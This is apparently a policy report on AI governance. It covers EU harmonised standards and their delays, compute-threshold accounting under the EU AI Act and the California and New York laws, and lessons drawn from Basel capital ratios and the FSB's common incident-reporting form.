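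The trade route is still weak for frontier models. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is arguably a service, which falls under a different agreement with looser rules on standards. A government can also cite national security, which the agreement recognizes as a legitimate goal, as a reason to depart from the standard. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since 2019, so a losing government can stall a case by appealing.

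Public purchasing can make a standard compulsory faster than legislation, because no parliament has to vote. The WTO's procurement agreement, which binds only the members that have joined it, requires public buyers to base technical specifications on international standards where appropriate. In the United States, a 1995 law directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. If a health ministry demands an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from every bidder, the standard becomes compulsory, but only for companies that want the contract.

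The EU gives standards the most force. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, reviews the result against the law, and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the reference creates a presumption of conformity, which means regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method but then has to show that it is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard.

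The first standard to have its reference published under the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission published the reference in October 2026, and companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. Article 17 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement.

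### How the European committee fell behind

EN 18286 is the work of JTC 21, an AI committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission gave the two bodies until the end of April 2025 to produce a set of standards supporting the AI Act, which was then still a draft. They missed the deadline by a wide margin.

Adam Leon Smith, a British expert who also helped lead SC 42's work on testing, gives several reasons in *What happened*. The standards were complex, the standards bodies had few resources, and the timetable was tight from the start. JTC 21 was also one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, so consensus took time. It could not simply copy international standards, because some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in them. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, largely lets an organisation decide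 how much risk is acceptable, while the Act sets legal requirements to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure so that they could publish the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard that did well at the enquiry stage could skip the formal vote, in which case comments from that stage would wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measures exceptional and temporary. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

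The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, before most of the standards would exist. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says the change was meant to allow time for the standards and other support to be put in place. The heads of Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, so the late standards were probably not the only reason for the change, though they gave the companies a strong argument. EN 18286, the first standard to be completed, received its legal status more than two months after the original start date.

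The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Developers of these models can rely on a code of practice while no harmonised standard exists. If the EU had also delayed those duties until a standard existed, frontier developers might have gained the same extra time.

The delay shows a drawback of giving legal force to voluntary standards. Lawmakers can set a deadline, but they cannot make a committee of volunteers agree by then. Much of the drafting also happens out of public view. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

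JTC 21 and SC 42 can develop standards together, and SC 42 formed a group for that purpose in 2022. But the EU still ended up with its own quality management text, which only European national bodies vote on. An American or Chinese company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore have further work to do before it can sell a high-risk system in Europe.

### ISO and its rivals

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments, also writes AI standards. Critics say that its procedures are not rigorous enough to keep out weak or politically motivated proposals, and Fort reports that some major American companies have left as a result. She considers ISO and IEC more promising because they are independent of governments. Some of their national members are state agencies, however, so that independence is only partial.

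China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Besides China, the signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, none of which belongs to NAAIMES. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. He later called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

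The aims Xinhua reports for WAICO are broad, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and do not include technical standards. WAICO is therefore only a potential competitor to ISO. It could become a serious one because the WTO agreement does not list approved standards bodies. If WAICO admitted any WTO member and began publishing standards, its members could argue that these were international standards too. A government that disliked an ISO standard could then cite a WAICO one instead. For now, China has little reason to choose between them, since it votes in SC 42 and leads WAICO.

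### Should the testing institutes write standards?

ISO delegates know how to run a committee, but they often know less about advanced AI than the companies whose products they discuss. Fort worries that this could let industry capture the process. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have technical staff and no product to sell. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) expected the institutes' expertise and funding to improve standards and speed up their development. Fort sets out three ways to involve the institutes and rates each on speed of response, legitimacy and expertise.

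| Fort's model | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

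NAAIMES comes closest to the allied model, and it moved quickly from its first common positions to a guidance document, in about five months. But its members have not yet agreed on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, so common safety thresholds seem distant. Fort suggests that the allies could later submit their standards to SC 42. That would also solve the problem of WTO recognition, but the standards would have to go through SC 42's slower procedure.

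The American-Chinese model faces the main barrier Fort identified in 2024, American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies. NIST's stated reasons for working in NAAIMES suggest that this suspicion remains. Fort's choice of incident response plans still makes sense, because two rivals can agree on how to respond to an accident without showing each other their AI models.

Advising SC 42 is the easiest option, since the committee already exists and includes China. An institute could advise its national standards body or have one of its experts nominated to a working group. Most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff.

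All three models depend on whether frontier testing is stable enough to standardise. The institutes' exercises suggest that most of it is not. In November 2024 they were comparing scores on school arithmetic, and by July 2025 they had moved on to agents. If SC 42 had started a standard in November 2024, it would appear around November 2027 on the default timetable. Part 3 of the testing series shows that standards on even less specialised subjects can take longer than the timetable allows.

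The opposing view has some support in a 2024 NIST plan that Fort cites. The plan listed shared testing practices and incident response plans among the subjects that were both urgent and ready for standards. It listed interpretability, the study of how models work inside, among those that needed more research, which counts against Fort's own example for the global model.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the standard covers how to run and report a test but not what the test contains. Benchmarks change every year, while laboratories will always need to report their settings and the uncertainty of their results. The network has already agreed on much of this.

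British experts were leading SC 42's group on testing in late 2024, so the UK institute could join that work fairly directly through the British Standards Institution. It would have to decide what to withhold, because its most valuable tests concern hacking and biological weapons and anyone can buy the documents SC 42 writes.

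## Counting the computation used to train a model

An AI developer can owe legal duties in the EU, California and, from January 2027, New York because of how much computation it used to train a model, even before anyone has tested the model. California and New York set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times as high as the EU's. The EU gives detailed instructions for calculating the total, while the state laws cover the calculation in one sentence.

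### Why laws use training compute

A developer knows how much compute it will use to train a model before it starts, because it has to reserve thousands of chips. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn this only after training, or even after release. By then someone may have misused or stolen the model.

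A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2. He expected that international rules would need to cover only five to ten of the largest companies. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need big data centres and a lot of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can restrict the supply of AI chips, as the United States does through export controls.

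The European Commission uses training compute as a measure in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) because it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

### Two ways to estimate it

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips run forward through the model to predict what comes next, then backward to work out how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about four. The *operation count* is therefore:

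FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Commission's version uses all the parameters, but it applies only to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Each pass over the same text counts. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about ten trillion training tokens.

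The *hardware count* starts from the chips instead:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A developer can measure it, but an outsider usually has to guess. Assuming 50% when the true figure is 35% would make the estimate of training computation 43% too high.

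Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters on 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. The operation count gives 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer uses 20,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, so the hardware count gives about 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

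The two results differ by about 12%. Some of that gap could be computation that the formula leaves out, such as steps the chips repeated after a fault. Chips also often redo calculations to save memory. The Commission lets developers exclude this recomputation, so a developer using the hardware count could subtract it.

This first run is called pre-training. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Suppose that reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, and that the developer also uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to have another model write practice problems, known as synthetic data.

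| Stage (in units of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) | Operation count | Hardware count |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Synthetic data | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| Total without synthetic data | 9.6 | 10.8 |

If the developer counts everything, the model passes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by both the operation count and the hardware count. If it counts only pre-training, the model falls well short. If it leaves out only the computation used to generate synthetic data, the operation count is just under 10<sup>26</sup> and the hardware count is just over. Two companies could therefore train identical models, count honestly and have different legal duties, much as two banks can assign different risk weights to the same loan.

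The compute used in real reinforcement learning is harder to count than this example suggests. The model writes many attempts at each task, which needs only forward passes, and then learns from some of them. Multiplying every token by six would overstate the compute, and ignoring the attempts would understate it. The hardware count avoids this problem if the developer has kept good records of what each chip did.

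### What the EU counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the computation used to train it exceeds a threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission's guidelines explain how to calculate the total computation. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

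The general rule is that developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning. If a developer merges several models or starts from an existing one, it also counts the compute that produced the weights it reused.

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of it. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the compute for all 100. This is sensible, because the developer had to generate all 100 to select those ten. But the rule is awkward to apply, since a developer may generate data for several purposes and use only part of it in the final training mix.

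The Commission does not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell this data apart from other public text. A developer that published its own synthetic data could identify that data, yet it could apparently still leave out the compute used to generate it. Publishing the data would also give it to the developer's competitors.

The developer can also leave out:

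- tests of the finished model, including red-teaming;
- research whose only lasting product is what the staff learned from it;
- failed experiments in making synthetic data, if the developer discards the results;
- the training of helper models, such as the one that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

The guidelines do not specifically discuss failed training runs. If a run fails and the developer starts again from nothing, the compute used in the failed run appears not to count, because it contributed only to what the staff learned. If the developer restarts from weights saved during the failed run, the compute that produced those weights counts.

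Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. A developer that estimates 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is under the threshold, but the true figure could be as high as 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> within the permitted margin. The margin is generous, but developers must make their first estimate before pre-training begins, when they cannot know how the run will go.

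If that estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. Otherwise, the developer keeps tracking the total. The count continues after release, because the Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model. A model released at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a few months later through further reinforcement learning.

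A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot succeed by citing safeguards, which in the Commission's view reduce the model's risks but do not remove it from the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

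### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The codified text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer cannot escape the law by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

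New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a different definition, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) amended it to use California's wording almost exactly. The governor signed the bill in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

| Question | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as a presumption the developer can contest | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as part of the definition |
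| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Included | Included |
| Synthetic data | Included unless public, with discarded samples | No mention |
| Failed runs | Apparently excluded unless the developer reuses the weights | No mention |
| Error margin | 30% | None |
| Changes by another company | That company takes on duties above one-third of the original compute | No fraction |
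| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature |

The EU and the two states agree that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the original developer count toward a model's training computation. This matters because developers now spend far more on these stages than they did a few years ago.

The California and EU rules differ on synthetic data. A developer in California could argue that generating data is not "computing for the original training run". A regulator could reply that the list starts with "shall include" and so need not be complete. Both readings are plausible. In the invented example, if the developer had used the operation count, the state's answer would decide whether it was covered. The EU's rule would settle a similar dispute over a model one-tenth the size. That model's total would be 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with private synthetic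 data and 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> without it.

Neither state law addresses failed runs, but this probably matters less. "The original training run" most naturally means the run that produced the model, so an abandoned attempt would not count. But a large run may crash and restart dozens of times, and neither law specifies whether to count the compute used between each crash and the last saved copy before it.

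Under the EU guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the invented model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few companies currently reach these amounts.

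The American laws are less clear. They apply to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a free model built with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore probably not be covered, even though the model's total training computation exceeds the threshold.

Both states also limit the duty to publish a full safety framework to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train the world's largest model and still avoid that duty, whereas the EU's systemic-risk duties do not depend on revenue.

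SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The FRONTIER Act (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later training in almost the same words as California law. It would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. If it passed in that form, the United States would have one definition, which would still not mention synthetic data or failed runs.

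### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, often called the teacher. Under the EU guidelines, the developer counts the compute used to generate those outputs if they are private, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose the invented model, at 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, is the teacher. A developer uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to generate its answers and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train a small model on them. The small model's total is 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is under the EU threshold even if the model does many tasks nearly as well as its teacher.

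*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) treats distillation as a loophole. The obvious fix is to add the teacher model's compute to the distilled model's total, but this would put every model distilled from a frontier model over the threshold, including ones small enough to run on a phone.

As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered a distilled model if its teacher was a frontier model and its own compute cost more than $5 million. That would have covered serious attempts to copy a frontier model without covering hobbyists. New York dropped the clause when it adopted California's wording, which gave the two states a shared definition but handles distillation less well.

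### Does compute still indicate capability?

The oldest objection to compute thresholds is algorithmic progress. If better training methods let a developer match the invented model with a third of the compute, the new model would use about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the American laws would no longer cover it. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as training runs grow. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the two or three largest models in the world will cover many ordinary ones a few years later. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, therefore want the EU to raise its threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and review it regularly.

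Laws can correct for both problems, and the EU's law has more ways to do so than California's or New York's. The Commission can change the threshold, designate capable models below it and exempt weaker ones above it. California lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, according to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53. New York's new AI office must include any changes it recommends to the law in its annual reports from 2028, but only the legislature can make them.

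Another objection is that training compute leaves out the compute a model uses after training. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning often gives better answers. The invented model would use about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a hundred times as much as one with 1,000 tokens.

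Scholefield and colleagues found that some specialists would add inference compute to the training total. But it would take 125 million long answers, at 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP each, to use 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the total would mostly measure how popular a model was. The amount of reasoning allowed for each answer is a much better indicator of what the model can do. It belongs in test reports, next to the token limits that the testing institutes already record. Some inference compute enters the training total anyway, because reinforcement learning attempts and private synthetic data are both model outputs.

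More training compute does not always produce a more capable model. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but it probably used less training compute. OpenAI has not published the total for either model, so this comparison relies on outside estimates. GPT-5 likely did better with less compute because OpenAI put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, which improved the model more per operation.

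But a threshold only has to separate the models that deserve a closer look from those that don't, without ranking them, and both of these models were probably well above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This argument is weaker for a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because the newer and better model could fall below it even though the older one crossed it. The computation used for reinforcement learning may also grow until training totals rise again, in which case GPT-5 would look like an exception.

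Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less persuasive if performance stopped improving reliably with compute or if algorithms improved significantly. The second condition has partly come true. Compute is still an early, easily measured signal that a model needs testing, but low compute is a poor reason to leave a model untested.

### Nobody owns the counting rule

No international body is responsible for defining training compute. SC 42's testing standards and the guidance from the network of testing institutes (NAAIMES) cover how to test a model, not how to count the compute used to train it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has worked on measuring countries' AI computing capacity, which is a different quantity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that audits are difficult without a compute standard. It draws an analogy with financial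 accounting, where shared principles let investors compare companies that use different banks.

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for a compute-counting standard that would reduce opportunities for gaming, avoid discouraging safety work, and work consistently across companies and countries. The Commission's guidelines avoid discouraging safety work because safety tests don't count toward the total. They leave openings for gaming through distillation and published synthetic data. On consistency, they let each developer choose its own method within a 30% margin.

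In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, published a brief on measuring training compute. Casper and colleagues compare it with an early draft of the Commission's rules. Developers know the most about what happens during training, so a standard would need their advice. But they should not have the final say, because they gain from every category of computation that the standard leaves out.

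The EU's rules are the most likely starting point because they already require developers planning large models for the European market to estimate each model's compute. Other governments could ask developers for the same separate entries for pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, private synthetic data, reused weights and failed runs. Each government could then add up the entries that its own law counts, without copying the EU's threshold or exclusions. Developers would calculate the entries once, and California could add synthetic data later without asking for a new calculation. China could use the same entries without accepting an American or European threshold. Belfield noted in 2024 that a draft Chinese AI law already used a compute threshold.

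Agreement on the entries would not ensure that the figures are accurate. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Nuclear inspection offers the closest model for such checks. The entries would also reveal more than a total does, because a competitor that saw how much of the computation went to reinforcement learning would learn something about how the developer built the model. Developers would therefore probably give the breakdown only to governments, in confidence, and publish the total.

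## Shared capital ratios and incident forms in bank supervision

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the definition of the capital ratio, which supervisors around the world use to judge whether a bank could absorb heavy losses. Compute accounting has no equivalent body. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of wealthy economies, founded the Committee at the end of 1974, a few months after the German bank Herstatt failed without making payments it owed to banks in other countries. The Committee's members now include central banks and supervisors from the United States, China, the EU, India and Brazil.

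### Rules that members write into their own law

The Basel Committee has no founding treaty. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that the Committee is not an international organisation and has no legal personality, yet countries outside its membership also adopt its standards.

Each member of the Basel Committee sends a senior official, such as its head of bank supervision, who should have the authority to commit the institution. These officials usually meet three times a year and decide by consensus, according to the Committee's charter. The Committee publishes each agreed standard as a minimum, and each country's regulator or parliament writes it into binding national rules. *Policy development and implementation review* states that the Committee's decisions have no legal force, but that it expects members to adopt its standards fully,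 consistently and on time.

In 2012 the Basel Committee began checking whether its members' rules match the Basel standards. Officials from other member countries assess each jurisdiction, and the Committee publishes their findings with a grade. In December 2014 it graded the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU had excused banks from holding capital against some risks on derivatives trades with companies, governments and pension funds. The EU faced no penalty, but other supervisors could now see where its rules were weaker.

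Such a review can show that two countries have the same rules, but not that the rules produce the same results at their banks. The Committee has to test that separately.

### One set of loans, two ratios

A bank's capital is mostly money from its shareholders and profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The capital ratio is:

Capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

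A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a risk weight and adding up the results, so a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Capital must be at least 8% of the total, and further requirements raise this minimum for most banks.

A bank can take its risk weights from a standard table or, if its supervisor approves, calculate them with its own models. The models estimate how likely each borrower is to default and what share of the loan the bank would lose if they did. A formula set by the Basel Committee turns these estimates into a risk weight.

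| Loans to | Amount (€ million) | Standard weight | Weighted amount | Bank's own weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 400 | 0% | 0 | 5% | 20 |
| Home buyers | 400 | 35% | 140 | 15% | 60 |
| Companies | 200 | 100% | 200 | 65% | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 340 | | 210 |

The bank's ratio is 34 ÷ 340, or 10%, with the standard weights and 34 ÷ 210, or 16.2%, with its own. The loans are equally risky in both cases. The bank may have good evidence that its borrowers are unusually reliable, or its models may be too optimistic, and an investor who sees only the ratio cannot tell which.

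### The 2013 exercise

By 2013 outside analysts had noticed that risk weights varied widely between banks. The Basel Committee studied how much of the variation came from the loans and how much from the calculations, and reported the results in *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). An American and a Singaporean official led the study, and their group included Chinese and Russian supervisors.

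The Basel Committee gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers, which included 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank estimated how likely the borrowers it had lent to were to default, and most also estimated the share of the loan they would lose if that happened. Banks were limited to their own borrowers so that they would report the estimates they used in practice. The Committee then took the median risk weight for each borrower as a benchmark.

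To show how differences in risk weights affected capital ratios, the Committee assumed that every bank had a ratio of 10%, then recalculated it using the median weights for loans to governments, banks and companies. One bank's ratio fell to 7.8% and another's rose to 11.8%. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio moved by no more than one percentage point. Of the other ten, two fell by more than a point and eight rose by more than a point, which means those eight banks had weighted their loans more cautiously than their peers.

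The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. If two banks assign a loan the same chance of default, but one expects to lose 45% of it in a default and the other 20%, the first bank's risk weight is 2.25 times the second's. When the Committee replaced every bank's loss estimates with the median, the spread in risk weights for governments fell by about 70%.

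Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks had little data on what they would lose if one did, and many relied on expert judgement instead. Some estimated losses on loans to some of the world's largest companies using figures from loans to mid-sized firms. Risk assessors for frontier AI have a worse version of this problem, because the disasters that worry them most have never happened.

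These results have three limitations. Nobody knows the true risk of the loans, so a bank far from the median is not necessarily wrong. The borrowers on the list accounted for less than a tenth of the average bank's lending to companies. The Committee also had to assume equal loan amounts. Supervisors have full legal power over banks, but they chose not to ask how much each bank had lent to each borrower because the banks considered this sensitive.

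In separate data on more than 100 banks, up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights came from differences in what the banks had lent and to whom, rather than in how they calculated the weights.

### A limit on what models can save

In December 2017 the Committee let banks keep their own models but limited the models' effect with an output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. For the invented bank, the floor is 72.5% of €340 million, or €246.5 million. The bank must use this figure instead of its own €210 million, which lowers its ratio from 16.2% to 13.8%.

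The floor limits how far a bank's models can lower its requirement, but does not correct unusually high risk weights. It can also make the ratio less accurate for a bank whose loans are safe, which gives that bank less reason to prefer safe borrowers. The 2013 study warned of this trade-off, and added that some diversity in risk management is useful because it keeps banks from all moving in the same direction at once.

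That warning applies to AI testing too. If every institute ran an identical test, their scores would be easy to compare, but they would all miss any dangerous capability the test failed to detect. Each institute could avoid this by running a common method alongside its own, much as the floor lets banks keep using their own models with the standard weights. A regulator could similarly use a standard formula to set a minimum figure for training compute and let developers use their own method for anything higher.

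### Who has adopted the 2017 package

The output floor is in the last part of Basel III, the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee's members have adopted this part at very different speeds.

The EU's banking package entered into force in July 2024, and most of the new rules applied from 1 January 2025, as scheduled (PostTrade 360, *BCBS*, 2024). The output floor began at 50% and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The European Commission postponed the rules on trading risks in 2024 and again in 2025 because it feared they would put European banks at a disadvantage.

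*United Kingdom.* In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, delayed its version by a year, to 1 January 2027. It cited uncertainty about when the United States would act.

American regulators proposed their version of the Basel capital rules in 2023, and banks fiercely opposed it. In March 2026 the regulators withdrew it and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a congressional committee that she expected to finish the rules soon and that they were long overdue (Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*, a Turkish news report).

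In November 2024, the Basel Committee's members unanimously repeated that they expected every country to adopt the whole Basel III framework "consistently and as soon as possible" (the ABA Banking Journal's *Basel committee reaffirms commitment to Basel III framework* (2024)). The American agencies, which are members, joined the statement although the United States had no rule in place to adopt the framework.

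All three jurisdictions already use the capital ratio, and their banks publish it. The jurisdictions disagree about the latest changes to the calculation because these would make some banks hold more capital. A country gains by adopting the changes later than its rivals, since its banks can lend more with the same capital. Its delay gives the others a reason to wait.

Agreeing on a definition is mostly a coordination problem, in Arthur Stein's terms, until a legal duty depends on it. Changing the definition then changes what firms must do, so governments bargain over it as they would over the duty. The same could happen with training compute once governments try to agree on which entries count towards a legal threshold.

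### One form for many supervisors

A bank that operates in London, Frankfurt and Singapore may have to report the same cyberattack to several authorities. Each can have its own form, vocabulary and deadline, and the bank has to fill in the forms while it is still trying to stop the attack.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, designed a common form to reduce this duplication. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 fields, 39 of them optional. The fields fall into four groups and cover technical failures as well as cyberattacks.

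| Group | What an authority learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting details | Who is reporting, and to which authorities | The bank's name and a contact person |
| Incident details | What happened, when, and how the bank found out | Customers' data leaked |
| Impact assessment | Which services, customers and transactions suffered | Online banking failed in two countries |
| Incident closure | The cause, and what the bank will change | An employee opened a fraudulent email |

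Many existing forms mix up the event and its cause. Some list "phishing" as a type of incident, for example, though it describes how an attacker got in, not what happened next. FIRE has separate fields for the type of incident, the cause and the damage, so a bank can report a data leak on the first day without knowing who caused it.

A bank normally reports in three phases:

1. *Initial.* The bank warns the authority while the incident is still open and much is unknown.
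2. *Intermediate.* The bank updates the report as it learns more, up to the point at which it has dealt with the immediate damage.
3. *Final.* After its own review, the bank explains the cause and the lessons.

The unofficial online guide *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange* lists 19 essential fields for the first phase, 33 for the second and 48 for the third. The FSB kept the first report short so that it would not distract people from dealing with the incident.

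The bank also gives the incident a single reference number, which it uses in every report. Authorities that hold reports from the same bank can match them by this number and, if their laws allow, compare what they know. An authority that forwards a report should tell the bank it has done so.

A FIRE report may contain internet addresses, details of critical infrastructure and weaknesses the bank has not yet repaired, all useful to another attacker. The FSB asks authorities to protect the reports as carefully as other confidential information, and to forward them only to recipients who need them and can keep them safe. Firms that commented on the draft worried about confidentiality and legal liability, and the FSB (2025) responded by revising the text and reducing the number of fields.

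### What the common form leaves to each country

FIRE does not specify which incidents a bank must report, or how quickly. The FSB does not collect the reports. An authority may adopt all of the form, a few definitions or none of it, but one that claims full alignment should include every essential field and add no fields of its own. The same failure may still be reportable in one country and not in another.

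The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2024), which represents large financial firms, warned that banks could end up with an additional reporting format if some countries adopted FIRE and others kept their existing forms. The FSB argues that FIRE is useful even if no country adopts it, because a bank can fill it in once and translate the answers into each national form. GFMA expected this benefit to be limited in practice.

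The British authorities have adopted much of it. The PRA, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England will use a single set of reporting requirements from 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026). The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) describes one form that a firm completes in three phases. The PRA first proposed three separate reports, but merged them and cut the number of fields after firms complained about the burden.

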